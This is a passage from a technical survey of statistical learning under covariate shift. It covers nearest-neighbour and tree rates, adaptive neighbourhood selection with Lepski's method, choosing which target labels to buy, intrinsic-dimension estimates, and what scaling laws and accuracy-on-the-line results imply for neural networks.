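| Both | n_P^(−1/9) · n_Q^(−5/9) | 0.0013 |

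On its own, the source sample does about fifteen times worse than the target sample, but adding it to the target sample still cuts the error by 40%, because it is denser where most target inputs lie. Per unit of length there are 4,000,000 · e^(−4x) source examples and 10,000 · e^(−x) target examples. The two densities are equal at x = 2, and the source is denser below that point, where 86% of target inputs lie. At x = 1, for example, the source provides about 73,000 examples per unit of length, and the target provides 3,700.

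Averaging the pointwise formula with the actual densities gives about 0.0037 for the two samples together and 0.0065 for target labels alone. The absolute numbers depend on the constants, but the improvement is about the same. Combining the samples helps most when neither is clearly better alone. With 178 target labels, each sample alone gives 0.032 on the simplified scale, and together they give 0.012.

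Zamolodtchikov's lower bound does not cover this exponential pair. It applies when s_Q is strictly between 0 and 1, as it is for the Pareto distributions used in the construction, but exponential distributions have s_Q equal to 1. Zamolodtchikov leaves this borderline case to other constructions.

The bump argument closes the gap for this pair. It uses disjoint bumps along the line, each with the best local radius as its width and a small multiple of that radius as its height. The densities change by at most a constant factor within each bump, so the two samples together contain only limited evidence about whether the bump points up or down. Every method therefore gets a fixed share of the directions wrong, and the resulting error is of the same order as the averaged pointwise formula. The exponents 1/9 and 5/9 are thus the best possible, although the published theorem does not reach them.

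### How large the gain is for a power-law source

Zhou and Yang prove that the same effect occurs with bounded inputs. For the source density 3x², a uniform target and β = 1, their minimax rate has three regimes:

- With n_Q up to about n_P^(3/5), it is n_P^(−3/5), and the target labels do not affect the rate.
- With n_Q between n_P^(3/5) and n_P, it is (n_Q/n_P)^(1/2) · n_Q^(−2/3).
- With n_Q above n_P, it is n_Q^(−2/3), and the source labels do not affect the rate.

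The target sample is denser than the source sample only where n_P · x² is below n_Q, which is a share (n_Q/n_P)^(1/2) of the interval. The middle formula is the error from target labels alone multiplied by this share, because the source sample supplies enough data on the rest of the interval.

With a million source labels, the middle regime begins at about 4,000 target labels. Adding 10,000 target labels lowers the error scale only from 0.00025 to 0.00022. Combining the two samples helps most, in relative terms, at about 250,000 target labels, where either sample alone gives an error scale of 0.00025 and both together give half that.

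Zhou and Yang's simulations agree with the predicted exponents, but the advantage of combining the source and target samples grows slowly. They used a source density proportional to x³, between 3,000 and 100,000 source labels, and two values of β. In the middle regime, the theory predicts that the ratio of the better single-sample error to the combined error grows like n_P^0.04 to n_P^0.06, an increase of only 15% to 25% over the range they tested. They set the bandwidths using the true densities, so the experiments measure what is possible with full knowledge of the shift.

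### Distributions that the theory leaves out

Zamolodtchikov's theorems require bounded densities and a local-mass assumption. For some constant θ, every x in the support and every radius r up to 1,

p(x) · r^D / θ ≤ P(B(x,r)) ≤ θ · p(x) · r^D

and likewise for the target. Uniform, exponential and Pareto distributions satisfy this, but normal distributions do not. Far out in a normal tail, the density rises so steeply towards the centre that the inner edge of a ball contains nearly all its mass. For a standard normal distribution and r = 1, the ball around x = 5 has 11 times the mass that the density at its centre suggests, and the ball around x = 10 has over 700 times as much. No single θ works for all x.

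This failure is harmless for source coverage because the ball always contains at least as many examples as the density at x implies. The derivation of the rate n_P^(−min(s_P, R)) therefore still works for a learner that knows the density. If the source has mean 0, the target has mean 1 and both have variance 1, then s_P = 1. With β = D = 1, this is larger than R = 2/3, so the shift does not change the exponent. If the variances differ, s_P is the source variance divided by the target variance, and the exponent stays the same as long as the target variance is less than 1.5 times the source variance.

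The assumption also excludes densities that vanish at a point like a power of the distance to it, and it affects the rate for them. For the density 3x² and a uniform target, the average of p(X)^(−s) is finite only for s below 1/2, so the formula would give n^(−1/2), whereas the true rate is n^(−3/5). The formula treats f as impossible to estimate at inputs with n · p(x) below 1, meaning those below about n^(−1/2). But these inputs are close to better-covered ones, and a ball of radius n^(−1/5) around them contains enough examples to estimate f. In an exponential tail, by contrast, the uncovered region has well-covered inputs on only one side, and most of it is far from any data.

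To include targets of lower dimension than the source, Zamolodtchikov suggests allowing different powers of r for the two distributions but leaves the proof to later work.

### Estimating only the average over the target

Some applications need only an average over the target population, rather than an estimate of f at every input. A health service may want the average outcome of a treatment in a new population, or a company the average error of an existing model on its new users. Estimating such an average from labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs is much easier than estimating f everywhere, because errors at individual inputs partly cancel.

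Nearest-neighbour matching gives each target input the label of the closest source example, then averages these labels. To estimate a model's error, it averages the model's losses on the matched source examples instead. One neighbour is too few to estimate f(x), but it is enough here because averaging over many target inputs removes the noise, and using only the closest example keeps the bias small.

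Viel (2026) proves in *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer* that the squared error of this average is of order 1/n_P plus one over the number of unlabelled target inputs. With enough target inputs, the error itself therefore shrinks like n_P^(−1/2), the usual rate for an average. This result holds for Lipschitz functions in one or two dimensions. In higher dimensions the bias dominates, unless f is smoother and a local polynomial replaces the single neighbour.

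For coverage, the result requires that the average density ratio V² and the average of p(X)^(−1/2) over the target both be finite. The first condition arises because the number of target inputs whose closest source example is at x is roughly proportional to q(x)/p(x). Matching thus weights each source label by an approximate density ratio without estimating it, and the noise variance is of order V²/n_P.

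These conditions allow the target to have a somewhat heavier tail than the source. For exponential distributions, the target's rate parameter must be more than half the source's. Viel's more general conditions, which work directly with ball masses, also allow normal distributions. In one dimension, the target variance must be less than twice the source variance, but the means can differ by any amount.

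With poorer coverage, the n_P^(−1/2) accuracy is lost. Suppose that the integrals of q²/p^v and q/p^(v/2) are finite only for some v below 1. Viel shows that over the class of such problems, every method has a worst-case squared error of at least a constant times

1 / (n_P^v · (log n_P)²)

The bound holds no matter how many derivatives f has. Smoothness lets a method extrapolate slightly beyond the data, but not into a tail where the source has very little mass.

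For the exponential pair with rates 4 and 1, the integrals are finite for v below 1/2, so the guarantee for the error of the average weakens from n_P^(−1/2) to about n_P^(−1/4). With a million source labels and constants set to 1, that is 0.03 instead of 0.001. A direct calculation gives a similar error. Beyond x = 3.8, the million source examples have a density of less than one per unit of length, and 2.2% of the target inputs lie there. Their borrowed labels come from much smaller inputs and may be quite wrong, which can shift the average by about 0.02 if f varies by 1. Collecting more unlabelled target inputs does not reduce this error. However, the distances to the matched examples show which inputs cause it, and labelling a few of those inputs would help more than another million source labels.

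## Choosing neighbourhood sizes and labels when the shift is unknown

Achieving the best error rates in the earlier sections requires the right number of neighbours, bandwidth or tree depth. The formulas for these sizes contain the smoothness β, the target's dimension d, the margin exponent m and a measure of the shift such as γ or g. In practice these quantities are all unknown, so the user has to choose the size from the data.

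### Why cross-validation falls short

Cross-validation sets aside part of the labelled data, fits the method to the rest at several neighbourhood sizes, and keeps the size with the smallest error on the part set aside. This works well without shift, but under shift the user has to decide whether to test on target labels or source labels.

Target labels measure the error we want to minimise, but there are few of them. Suppose two tree depths have target error rates of 20% and 22% and give different answers on 10% of inputs. With 100 target labels, the measured difference averages 2 percentage points with a standard deviation of 3.2, so the worse depth scores better about a quarter of the time. Reducing the standard deviation to half the true difference takes about 1,000 target labels. More source labels improve both trees but don't reduce the noise in this comparison.

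Source labels are plentiful, but validating on them estimates the error on source inputs rather than target inputs. In the earlier example, the source density is 3x² and the target is uniform on [0, 1], with a million source labels, L = 1 and noise variance 1. The bandwidth with the smallest error on source inputs is about 0.006, because most source inputs lie where data are dense. The best single bandwidth for the target is 0.027. Using 0.006 instead raises the target error from about 0.0015 to about 0.01, and nearly all of that error comes from noise near x = 0.

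Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) proposed multiplying each held-out source error by the density ratio at its input. This corrects the average error for the shift, but Galbraith and Kpotufe point out that the method requires good estimates of the ratio, and that the ratio may not exist.

All these forms of cross-validation give one neighbourhood size for the whole space, although the best size varies from query to query. Kpotufe notes that choosing k at a single query x by cross-validation is difficult, because there is no reliable substitute for the true error at x.

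### What neighbour distances can settle

Kpotufe gives a rule for choosing k at x from the distances between x and the training inputs. For Lipschitz functions, the rule increases k until the noise, 1/k, roughly equals the squared bias, r_k², where r_k is the distance to the k-th neighbour. The full version multiplies 1/k by a factor that grows like the square of log n, to allow for noisy labels. Up to logarithms, the squared error then shrinks like n^(−2/(2+d)), where d is the local dimension around x, even though the rule doesn't require an estimate of d.

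The reasoning in the earlier derivation also applies under covariate shift. With the source density 3x² and a million labels, the simple version of the rule gives about 250 neighbours at x = 0 and about 13,100 at x = 0.5. These are the best values from the earlier table, which we calculated from the density.

However, how fast f changes can be estimated only from the labels, because distances don't depend on it. If the slope of f never exceeds 0.1, the best choice at x = 0 is about 3,900 neighbours, and using 250 instead makes the bound on the squared error eight times as large.

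### Lepski's method at one query

Lepski's method, named after the statistician Oleg Lepski, compares the estimates from neighbourhoods of different sizes with each other. While the bias is small, these estimates differ only because of noise. If a larger neighbourhood gives an answer that noise cannot explain, the neighbourhood has become too large. A common version uses intersecting confidence intervals:

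1. Average the labels of a few neighbours, and put an interval around the average that is wide enough to allow for the noise.
2. Double the number of neighbours, and compute the new average and its narrower interval.
3. Keep only the values that lie in every interval so far.
4. If some values remain, go back to step 2. If none remain, drop the latest interval and return the midpoint of the values that remained before it.

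For example, spread 10,000 inputs evenly over [0, 1], let f(z) = 0.3 + 2z with noise of standard deviation 0.5, and estimate f(0). The intervals extend three standard errors, or 1.5/√k, to each side. The table shows the expected averages, so that only the bias moves them:

| Neighbours k | Average | Interval | Values in all intervals so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.305 | 0.093 to 0.517 | 0.093 to 0.517 |
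| 100 | 0.310 | 0.160 to 0.460 | 0.160 to 0.460 |
| 200 | 0.320 | 0.214 to 0.426 | 0.214 to 0.426 |
| 400 | 0.340 | 0.265 to 0.415 | 0.265 to 0.415 |
| 800 | 0.380 | 0.327 to 0.433 | 0.327 to 0.415 |
| 1,600 | 0.460 | 0.423 to 0.498 | none |

The method stops at 1,600 neighbours and returns 0.371. The true value is 0.3, so the error is 0.071. The best k is about 230, with a typical error of 0.040, but finding it requires knowing the slope of f.

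The answer can't be far worse than the best one. If each interval is twice as wide as the noise alone requires, and k* is the largest k at which the bias is no bigger than the allowance for noise, then every interval up to k* contains f(x). These intervals therefore overlap, and the method does not stop before k*. If it continues past k*, its answer still lies in the interval at k*, which also contains f(x), so the error is at most the width of that interval. Because noise and bias are about equal at k*, this width is within a constant factor of the best achievable error.

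In classification, the method can also stop as soon as the remaining values all lie on one side of 1/2. If this happens before k*, f(x) lies on the same side and the prediction is correct.

The procedure uses only labels and counts of neighbours, so it needs no values for β, d, m or γ. It also avoids the problem with cross-validation, because every nearby source label helps to determine whether the neighbourhood is too large. It loses a logarithmic factor because the intervals must be correct for all queries and sizes at once, which makes them wider by a factor of about √(log n). Galbraith and Kpotufe note that such a loss is usually unavoidable when the parameters are unknown.

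The intervals can agree on a wrong value where the source has a gap. If the nearest examples are all far from x, even the smallest neighbourhood may be badly biased, and the widths of the intervals allow only for noise in the labels, not for bias from the lack of nearby inputs.

### Pruning a tree from the bottom up

Galbraith and Kpotufe apply Lepski's method to dyadic trees. For a query x, the algorithm starts in a small cell containing x, with side about 1/√n, where n is the total number of examples. It then moves up the branch, and the side of the cell doubles at each step. At each level it computes the average label and the interval

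average ± 2C/√N, with C = (1 + 2√(log n))/2

where N is the number of examples in the enlarged cell. It stops when the remaining values lie on one side of 1/2, when no values remain, or when it reaches the top. Different queries can stop at different depths, so the algorithm in effect prunes some branches more than others.

The resulting classifier reaches the oracle rate for trees, with n_P and n_Q replaced by n_P/log n_P and n_Q/log n_Q. If β + d > 1, it also benefits from good coverage near the decision boundary without knowing where the boundary is, because it classifies clear-cut queries using large cells.

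The tree's main practical advantage over nearest neighbours is speed. Building it takes on the order of n log n operations, and each query then takes at most about (log₂ n)/2 steps, or 10 for a million examples. Computing the answers for all cells in advance makes each later query a single lookup, and adding a new example takes about log n operations. Galbraith and Kpotufe state that nearest neighbours with Lepski's method takes n log n operations per query. This is the work needed to sort all the distances, about 20 million comparisons for a million examples. A faster search method would reduce it, but the number of neighbours to inspect would still grow like a power of n.

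The constant C in the theorem makes the intervals far too wide for small samples. With 1,100 examples, C is about 3.1, and a cell needs about 160 unanimous labels before its interval excludes 1/2. Galbraith and Kpotufe therefore set C to 1/4 in their experiments. The interval then extends 1/(2√N) to each side, which is only one standard deviation of an average of N coin tosses, and two matching labels are enough to end the search. The proof does not cover intervals this narrow, so the experiments test the algorithm's idea more than its guarantee.

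### Tests on real data

The experiments use public datasets that Galbraith and Kpotufe divided into source and target:

| Dataset | Features | Source | Target | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algerian forest fires | 11 | Sidi Bel Abbès region | Béjaïa region | 100 |
| MAGIC gamma-ray telescope | 10 | Other observations | Three chosen features above 0.3 | 2,500 |
| SUSY particle collisions | 18 | Other observations | Three chosen features above 0.1 | 5,000 |
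| Biodegradable chemicals | 41 | At most 75% carbon atoms | More than 75% carbon atoms | 200 |
| Canola or soybean fields | 174 | Other observations | Two chosen features above 0.25 | 5,000 |
| Wine quality | 11 | White wine | Red wine | 1,000 |

Except for the fires and the wines, the division is random, and each example has a 95% chance of going to the side shown. The trees split one feature at a time because, with this many features, halving them all at once would leave almost no useful levels. The theorem also covers these trees.

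Three baselines each use two-fold cross-validation to choose a single depth for the whole tree. The first validates on target labels alone, the second on all labels, and the third on all labels with the source errors weighted by estimated density ratios. The ratios come from the full dataset, including the test inputs, which gives the third baseline an advantage it would not have in practice.

The adaptive method did at least as well as the baselines in every setting, and considerably better on the fire, telescope and crop data. On the chemical data, testing on all labels, with or without weights, did about as well. The adaptive method's results also varied less from run to run, especially when source labels greatly outnumbered target labels. Galbraith and Kpotufe averaged results over 10 runs, or 50 for the fire data.

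It is unclear how much of this advantage comes from handling the shift. The weighted and unweighted baselines chose almost the same depths, which suggests that the shifts had little effect on the best depth. Galbraith and Kpotufe suspect this is peculiar to their datasets. The adaptive method also did slightly better on the telescope and crop data when there were no source examples, so part of the benefit probably comes from choosing a separate depth for each query.

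Uneven pruning alone does not explain the result, though. Another baseline, by Scott and Nowak (2006), also prunes some branches more than others, by penalizing tree size. On the fires and telescope data, it did worse than cross-validation on the target labels. It is sensitive to the strength of the penalty, which is hard to set with few target labels.

Galbraith and Kpotufe also tested the adaptive method on CART trees, which the theory does not cover. CART trees are a standard type whose splits depend on the labels. On the wine data and a dataset of faults in steel plates, the method again did at least as well as cross-validation, though its advantage was smaller.

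### Which target labels to buy

Sometimes a user has many unlabelled target inputs and can have some of them labelled. For this setting, Kpotufe and Martinet adapt a procedure by Berlind and Urner (2015) that requests a label only where source inputs are scarce.

A subset R of the pooled source and target inputs is a k-2k cover if every input in the pool either belongs to R or has at least k members of R among its 2k nearest neighbours in the pool. For k = 10, every input outside R must have at least 10 members of R among its 20 nearest neighbours.

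The procedure starts with a set R containing all source inputs. It adds to R every target input that has fewer than k members of R among its 2k nearest neighbours, then doubles k and repeats. The user requests labels for the target inputs in R and applies Lepski's method to the labelled examples. The user therefore requests labels for every target input in regions without source inputs and for none that are surrounded by source inputs.

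Skipping the other labels loses only a constant factor, because for every i up to k, the i-th nearest member of R is at most three times as far from x as the (i+k)-th nearest input in the pool. Let s be the distance to the (i+k)-th nearest input, and suppose that fewer than i members of R lie within 3s of x. At least i + k inputs lie within s of x, so one of them, x′, is not in R. The ball of radius 2s around x′ contains all these inputs but fewer than i members of R. Then x′ has fewer than k members of R among its 2k nearest neighbours, so the procedure would have added x′ to R, which is a contradiction.

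The classifier reaches the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors without knowing β, d, m or γ. If no ball of radius r has target mass above a constant times r^d, then with high probability the procedure buys no labels at all whenever

n_P^(d/(d+γ)) ≥ C · n_Q

where C depends on γ and d. The distance between neighbouring target inputs is about n_Q^(−1/d), and the condition requires a ball of this radius to contain at least a constant number of source inputs.

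This is stricter than necessary. The source sample is worth n_P^((2β+d)/(2β+d+γ)) target labels for an evenly spread target, so a smaller number of target labels does not improve the rate. With D = 10, d = 2, β = 1 and all constants set to 1, the thresholds compare as follows:

| Source labels | Target inputs for which the theorem rules out purchases | Target labels that the source is worth |
|---|---|---|
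| 1 million | 16 | 100 |
| 1 billion | 63 | 1,000 |
| 1 trillion | 251 | 10,000 |

For 100 target inputs, the ideal threshold is a million source labels, but the theorem requires 10 billion because the two thresholds refer to different radii. With a million source labels and 100 target labels, the best averaging radius is 0.32, and a ball of that radius contains about 10 source and 10 target examples. Neighbouring target inputs are only 0.1 apart, and a ball of radius 0.1 contains about 0.0001 source examples. Since the best k is unknown, the cover has to work at this smaller radius too. Kpotufe and Martinet leave open whether a procedure that does not know β and m can do better.

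The algorithm may request fewer labels than the table suggests. It starts at a k proportional to log n, which is about 165 for a million source examples in ten dimensions and an allowed failure probability δ of 5%. If the pool contains no more than 165 target inputs, at least half of any 330 neighbours are source inputs, so the algorithm requests no labels. At this sample size, the logarithm affects the number of labels requested more than the difference between the exponents does.

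### Estimating the target's dimension

Wang and colleagues take a different approach. They estimate the target's dimension d from the target inputs and then use Lepski's method only for the unknown smoothness. Their estimator of d, which comes from Farahmand and colleagues (2007), compares two neighbour distances. If ball mass grows like r^d, a ball with twice as many inputs has a radius 2^(1/d) times as large. Solving for d gives

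d̂ = log 2 / log(r_k / r_(k/2))

where r_k and r_(k/2) are the distances from a target input to its k-th and k/2-th nearest neighbours. A ratio of 1.41 means dimension 2, and a ratio of 1.07 means dimension 10. Wang and colleagues round the result at each target input to a whole number, then take the average or the most common value.

An estimate of the dimension from a single input is noisy. With k = 100 and data spread evenly around the input, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 14% of the true dimension. Rounding the estimate to the nearest whole number gives the true dimension about 91% of the time when that dimension is 2, but about 27% of the time when it is 10.

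Averaging over many inputs removes most of this noise, but not the error from balls that are too large. Putting the 100th neighbour within 0.1 takes about 3,200 inputs on a two-dimensional sheet of area 1, and about 400 billion in a ten-dimensional cube of side 1. With 10,000 inputs in this cube, the ball around the centre that contains 100 of them has a radius of at least 0.57, so it extends beyond the nearest faces. The mass inside the ball then grows more slowly than r^10, and the estimate is too low.

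Farahmand and colleagues proved that the probability of a wrong answer falls exponentially with the sample size, at a rate that depends on d but not on the number of coordinates. Wang and colleagues conclude that the estimator works very well even for moderately large samples. Their conclusion is plausible in dimension 2, but the conflicting estimates for handwritten digits suggest that it is not plausible in dimension 10 or above.

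Kpotufe warned that the best rate requires the exact dimension, because any other value changes the exponent. But at realistic sample sizes, the added error from a wrong value can be small. One example has D = 10, d = 2 and β = 1, with a million source labels and 1,000 target labels. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the sum of noise and squared bias is 0.063 with the correct d, 0.074 if the user assumes d = 3, and 0.11 if the user assumes d = 1.

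The 6,742 images of the digit 1, with most estimates between 7.9 and 15.4, show a similar contrast. Without shift, the best k for Lipschitz functions grows like n^(2/(2+d)), which is about 6 at the lower estimate and about 3 at the higher one. The choice of k hardly depends on which is right, but the amount of data needed to halve the error differs by a factor of about 13. **Current dimension estimates may be good enough to set k, but they are too uncertain to predict how much data a given accuracy requires.**

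### Adaptive local polynomials

With an estimate of d in hand, Wang and colleagues try a grid of smoothness values between a lower and an upper limit that the user supplies. Each value b gives a bandwidth

h_b = constant · ((n_Q + n_P^((2b+d)/(2b+D))) / log n)^(−1/(2b+d))

A larger b gives a larger bandwidth. In the example with D = 10 and d = 2, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bandwidth is 0.10 for b = 0.5, 0.17 for b = 1 and 0.35 for b = 2.5. For each b, the method computes the local polynomial estimate at x. It then picks the largest b whose estimate differs from the estimate for every smaller b′ by at most a constant times (h_b′)^b′. This is Lepski's method again, except that it limits the difference between two estimates instead of requiring intervals to overlap.

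The squared error reaches the minimax rate up to a logarithmic factor if the labels are bounded and the estimate of d is correct with probability tending to one. The guarantee covers only targets whose thickness δ is well below the threshold at which the rate changes. For thicker targets, the best bandwidth depends on δ, which the method does not estimate. The user must also set the constants in the bandwidth and in the limit on the differences. If the limit is too small, noise causes the method to reject good bandwidths.

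### What unlabelled target inputs can show

Unlabelled inputs cannot improve the minimax rate, but the user can use them to find where the source covers the target poorly. One way is to measure the distance from each target input to its 100th nearest source input. In the earlier example of a two-dimensional sheet in a ten-dimensional cube, with a million source inputs, this distance is about 0.36 at the centre of the sheet. If 1% of the source inputs lie on the sheet, the distance falls to about 0.056.

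The formula for d̂, applied to the distances from a target input to its source neighbours, gives the source's dimension around that input. This dimension is about 10 for the plain cube and about 2 if 1% of the source inputs lie on the sheet. A user can therefore check whether a large collection contains a part that resembles the target, and whether that part covers all of the target or only half.

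The check needs few inputs, since a sample of 300 target inputs has a 95% chance of including at least one from any given region that contains 1% of the target distribution. If that input is far from all source inputs, labels near it are likely to be more useful than more source labels. In classification, the best inputs to label are poorly covered ones where the values that Lepski's method leaves for the regression function still include 1/2.

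The distances do not measure how much f changes between a target input and its nearest source examples, so a large distance may be harmless. Unlabelled inputs also cannot show whether a label has a different meaning in the target. Checking this requires some target labels from well-covered regions, where the source already predicts f accurately. If those labels differ from the predictions more often than noise can explain, the covariate shift assumption is wrong, and changing the neighbourhood size will not fix the error.

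## What the theory predicts for neural networks after deployment

Every lower bound given so far also holds for neural networks. If we know only that f is smooth, a network trained on source labels alone cannot beat the rate n_P^(−2β/(2β+D)) in the worst case, whatever its size or architecture. It also cannot find a bump in f in a region with no source inputs.

At the dimensions estimated for real images, this rate is far too slow to explain how networks learn from them, so the functions networks learn must have more structure than smoothness. How well a network performs on new inputs then depends on whether the same structure holds for those inputs.

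### What structure adds

Suppose the effect of a drug is the sum of an effect of age and an effect of dose. The source contains young patients on low and high doses and old patients on low doses, but no old patients on high doses. A local average has no data for the missing group. With the sum, the missing value follows from the others:

f(old, high) = f(old, low) + f(young, high) − f(young, low)

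The source then has to cover each variable but not every combination of variables. If age and dose interact, the formula gives a wrong answer, and the mistake can't be detected from the source labels.

When the target function is a sum of functions of separate groups of variables, networks can exploit that structure without being given the groups. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) reports experiments with networks trained on such sums. As the networks grew, the error fell at a rate that depended on the dimension of the highest-dimensional group, not on the total dimension.

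Symmetry helps in a similar way. If moving an object within a picture never changes its label, one source image can stand in for all its shifted copies. Convolutional networks have this symmetry built in because they apply the same weights at every position. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) mentions toy models of hierarchical data in which convolutional networks outperform transformers for this reason.

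### Extrapolation with polynomials

A parametric form can carry a learner well beyond its data, and Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios*, work out how far for polynomials. They assume that f and its estimate f̂ both have degree at most ℓ, and that the logarithm of the target density is concave, as it is for normal distributions and for uniform distributions on an interval. Then

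E_Q[(f̂(X) − f(X))²] ≤ C_ℓ · b′^(2ℓ) · E_P[(f̂(X) − f(X))²]

where b′ is the largest value of p(x)/q(x) and C_ℓ depends only on ℓ. This is the inverse of the ratio used in importance weighting. The usual ratio q(x)/p(x) can be infinite on much of the target. The proof works because a low-degree polynomial cannot be close to zero on a sizeable part of the target and large on most of the rest.

For example, suppose the source is uniform on [0, 1/2] and the target is uniform on [0, 1]. Half of the target lies outside the source's support, so γ is infinite. For Lipschitz functions with L = 1, the worst-case squared error at x = 1 is at least 0.06, however much source data there is. But if f is a straight line, the target error of any fitted line is at most 7.5 times its source error.

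The expected squared error of least squares on the target is the noise variance divided by the number of source labels, times a factor that grows quickly with the degree of the polynomial and is about two million for degree 5. With a million source labels and noise variance 1/4, the error is about 0.000002 for a line and about 0.5 for a polynomial of degree 5, so the assumed form has to be simple as well as correct.

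Kalavasis and colleagues also handle disjoint supports by comparing the source and target with a third distribution that spans both. When the source is on [0, 1] and the target is on [2, 3], every measure of shift in the earlier sections is infinite or at its maximum, but for a straight line, the target error is still at most 50 times the source error.

Yes-or-no features behave differently. Suppose each input is a list of values that are −1 or 1, and f(x) = x₁ + 1. If x₁ is −1 in every source example, f is zero there, so a learner that always predicts zero makes no errors on the source. On a target where x₁ is equally often −1 and 1, its mean squared error is 2. A model trained on scans from a single hospital has the same problem with any feature that never varies within that hospital. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that transfer is still possible if flipping any single input value changes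 the error f̂ − f very little. For one simple kind of network, they show that this condition holds early in training but fails later.

Ordinary networks have no such guarantee. As an illustration, Kalavasis and colleagues fitted f(x, y) = sin(2πx) · sin(2πy) on the rectangle [0, 1] × [−1, 1], using noise-free labels. A polynomial of degree 20 continued the pattern over much of the surrounding area, while a six-layer network failed immediately outside the rectangle. The polynomial would also fail with much label noise, because the factor grows so fast with the degree. The network's failure is more instructive because the network had fitted the same data but continued them differently.

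### Dimension and the speed of learning

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* gives the most direct evidence that the dimension of the data matters for networks, as it does for local averages. Its experiments used an image generator with 16, 32, 64 or 128 free inputs, a number that caps the intrinsic dimension of the images. A standard network trained to tell two dog breeds apart needed more examples to reach a given error when the generator had more free inputs. With the number of free inputs fixed at 128, enlarging the images from 16 to 256 pixels a side had little or no effect.

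Real image datasets with higher estimated dimensions were generally harder to learn, from handwritten digits up to ImageNet. The pattern was looser than for generated images. Some learning curves crossed at small sample sizes, and house numbers and small photographs differed less in difficulty than their dimensions suggested.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, explain the link with a version of the nearest-neighbour argument. Without label noise there is no need to average, so the error depends only on the distance to the nearest training example, which shrinks like n^(−1/d). Many networks are built from straight pieces, which miss a smooth function by about the square of this distance. The squared error is then of order

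n^(−4/d)

Sharma and Kaplan derived the same exponent, 4/d, with the number of parameters in place of n. They describe this as the generic case, and the exponent can be larger if f is unusually simple.

Under covariate shift, D replaces d in the exponent, as it did for local averages. The scaling studies do not test this prediction, because their training and test data come from the same distribution.

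In artificial problems, where one network generates the labels and another learns them, the measured exponents matched 4/d well. Bahri and colleagues call the relationship "less clear" for real images. They found that switching to another image collection or adding noise changed the exponent considerably, but merging classes did not. This fits a theory in which the inputs determine how fast the network learns.

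Later work supports 4/d as a lower bound on the exponent but not as a prediction of its value. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) is a good test because the dimension is known. Its networks learned a formula from particle physics that depends on five variables, so the exponent should be at least 0.8. The measured exponents for the amount of data were between 1.7 and 1.9. Ten times as much data therefore reduced the squared error by a factor of 53 to 85, whereas an exponent of 4/d would give a factor of 6. The formula is probably much smoother than the theory assumes in the generic case.

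Inferring the dimension of the data from an exponent is therefore unreliable. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports an exponent of about 0.54 for a family of chemistry models and infers that the data have a low dimension, which would make coverage the likely bottleneck. But an exponent of 0.54 implies only that the dimension is at least 7. In the physics example, the same calculation gives a lower bound of about 2, but the true dimension is 5.

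### Language models fit the dimension theory poorly

For language models, Sharma and Kaplan used a published exponent of 0.076 for the number of parameters, which corresponds to a dimension of 53. They measured the dimension of the models' internal features as at least 90. This is consistent with the inequality but not very useful for prediction.

The exponent also depends on how people train the models. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses 2/d as the exponent and infers a dimension of 26.3 from the same published figure. It infers only 5.7 from a later set of models whose developers balanced data and model size better. The dimension of language did not change that much between the two sets of models. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) finds measured and predicted exponents of similar size, but only by allowing a range of smoothness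 values, and it does not claim close agreement.

Cagnetta and colleagues do without a dimension and derive the exponent from two statistics of the text. One is how fast the correlation between two words fades with the distance between them. In TinyStories, a collection of simple generated stories, it falls like (distance)^(−0.88). Sampling noise in a text of T words is of order T^(−1/2), so a model can detect correlations only up to a distance of about

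T^(1/(2 × 0.88)) = T^0.57

The other statistic is how much an extra stretch of context helps to predict the next word. The remaining uncertainty falls like (length of context)^(−0.325). Combining the two gives an excess loss of order T^(−0.185). For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the exponent is 0.141. (The units are tokens, which are words or parts of words.)

The predictions agreed with most of the measurements, with no parameters fitted to the learning curves. At these rates, reducing the excess loss to a tenth of its value takes about 250,000 times as much text for the stories and about 12 million times as much for the articles. The tests used small models and contexts of a few tens of tokens, so it is still unknown whether the theory holds for today's largest models.

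Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the data hardly affect the exponent. In their account, the loss falls as the amount of text to the power −1/3 because of how language models turn scores into probabilities, and harder data would raise the whole error curve without flattening it. They point to two fits of the same published models, with exponents of 0.28 and 0.37. Those values are compatible with 1/3, but the gap between them shows that such data give only a rough estimate of the exponent. Liu and Gore consider models that see each text once, while Cagnetta and colleagues consider models limited by a fixed body of text, so the two theories may describe different situations.

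Neither theory uses ball mass. **For language models, a measured dimension is currently not a sound basis for predicting how much data a new use will require.**

### Accuracy before and after a shift

Coverage might still matter when the inputs change, even if dimension predicts the exponents badly. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models on source data only and tested each one on new examples from both the source and target distributions. They plotted target accuracy against source accuracy, on a scale that stretches the ends near 0% and 100%, and fitted a straight line. An R² of 1 would mean that source accuracy determines target accuracy exactly.

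| Source | Target | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | A new test set collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | A new test set collected in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | The worst region in 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras at new locations | 66 | 0.881 |
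| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras at new locations | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours, random forests and deep networks all lay on the same line. Varying the share of the data used for training between 1% and 80% only moved a model along that line.

If the source covers the target reasonably well, we would expect source and target error to fall together, because more source data reduces both. The shift affects all methods because it changes the data, not the algorithm. The theory doesn't explain why the line relating the two errors is so straight, or why such different methods share it. Miller and colleagues did not measure coverage, so their lines are compatible with the theory but don't confirm its exponents.

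Larger models often look more robust, but this may just reflect their higher accuracy on the source data. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested image classifiers on increasingly strong disturbances and found that larger models lost less accuracy. The number of parameters made no further difference after correcting for source accuracy.

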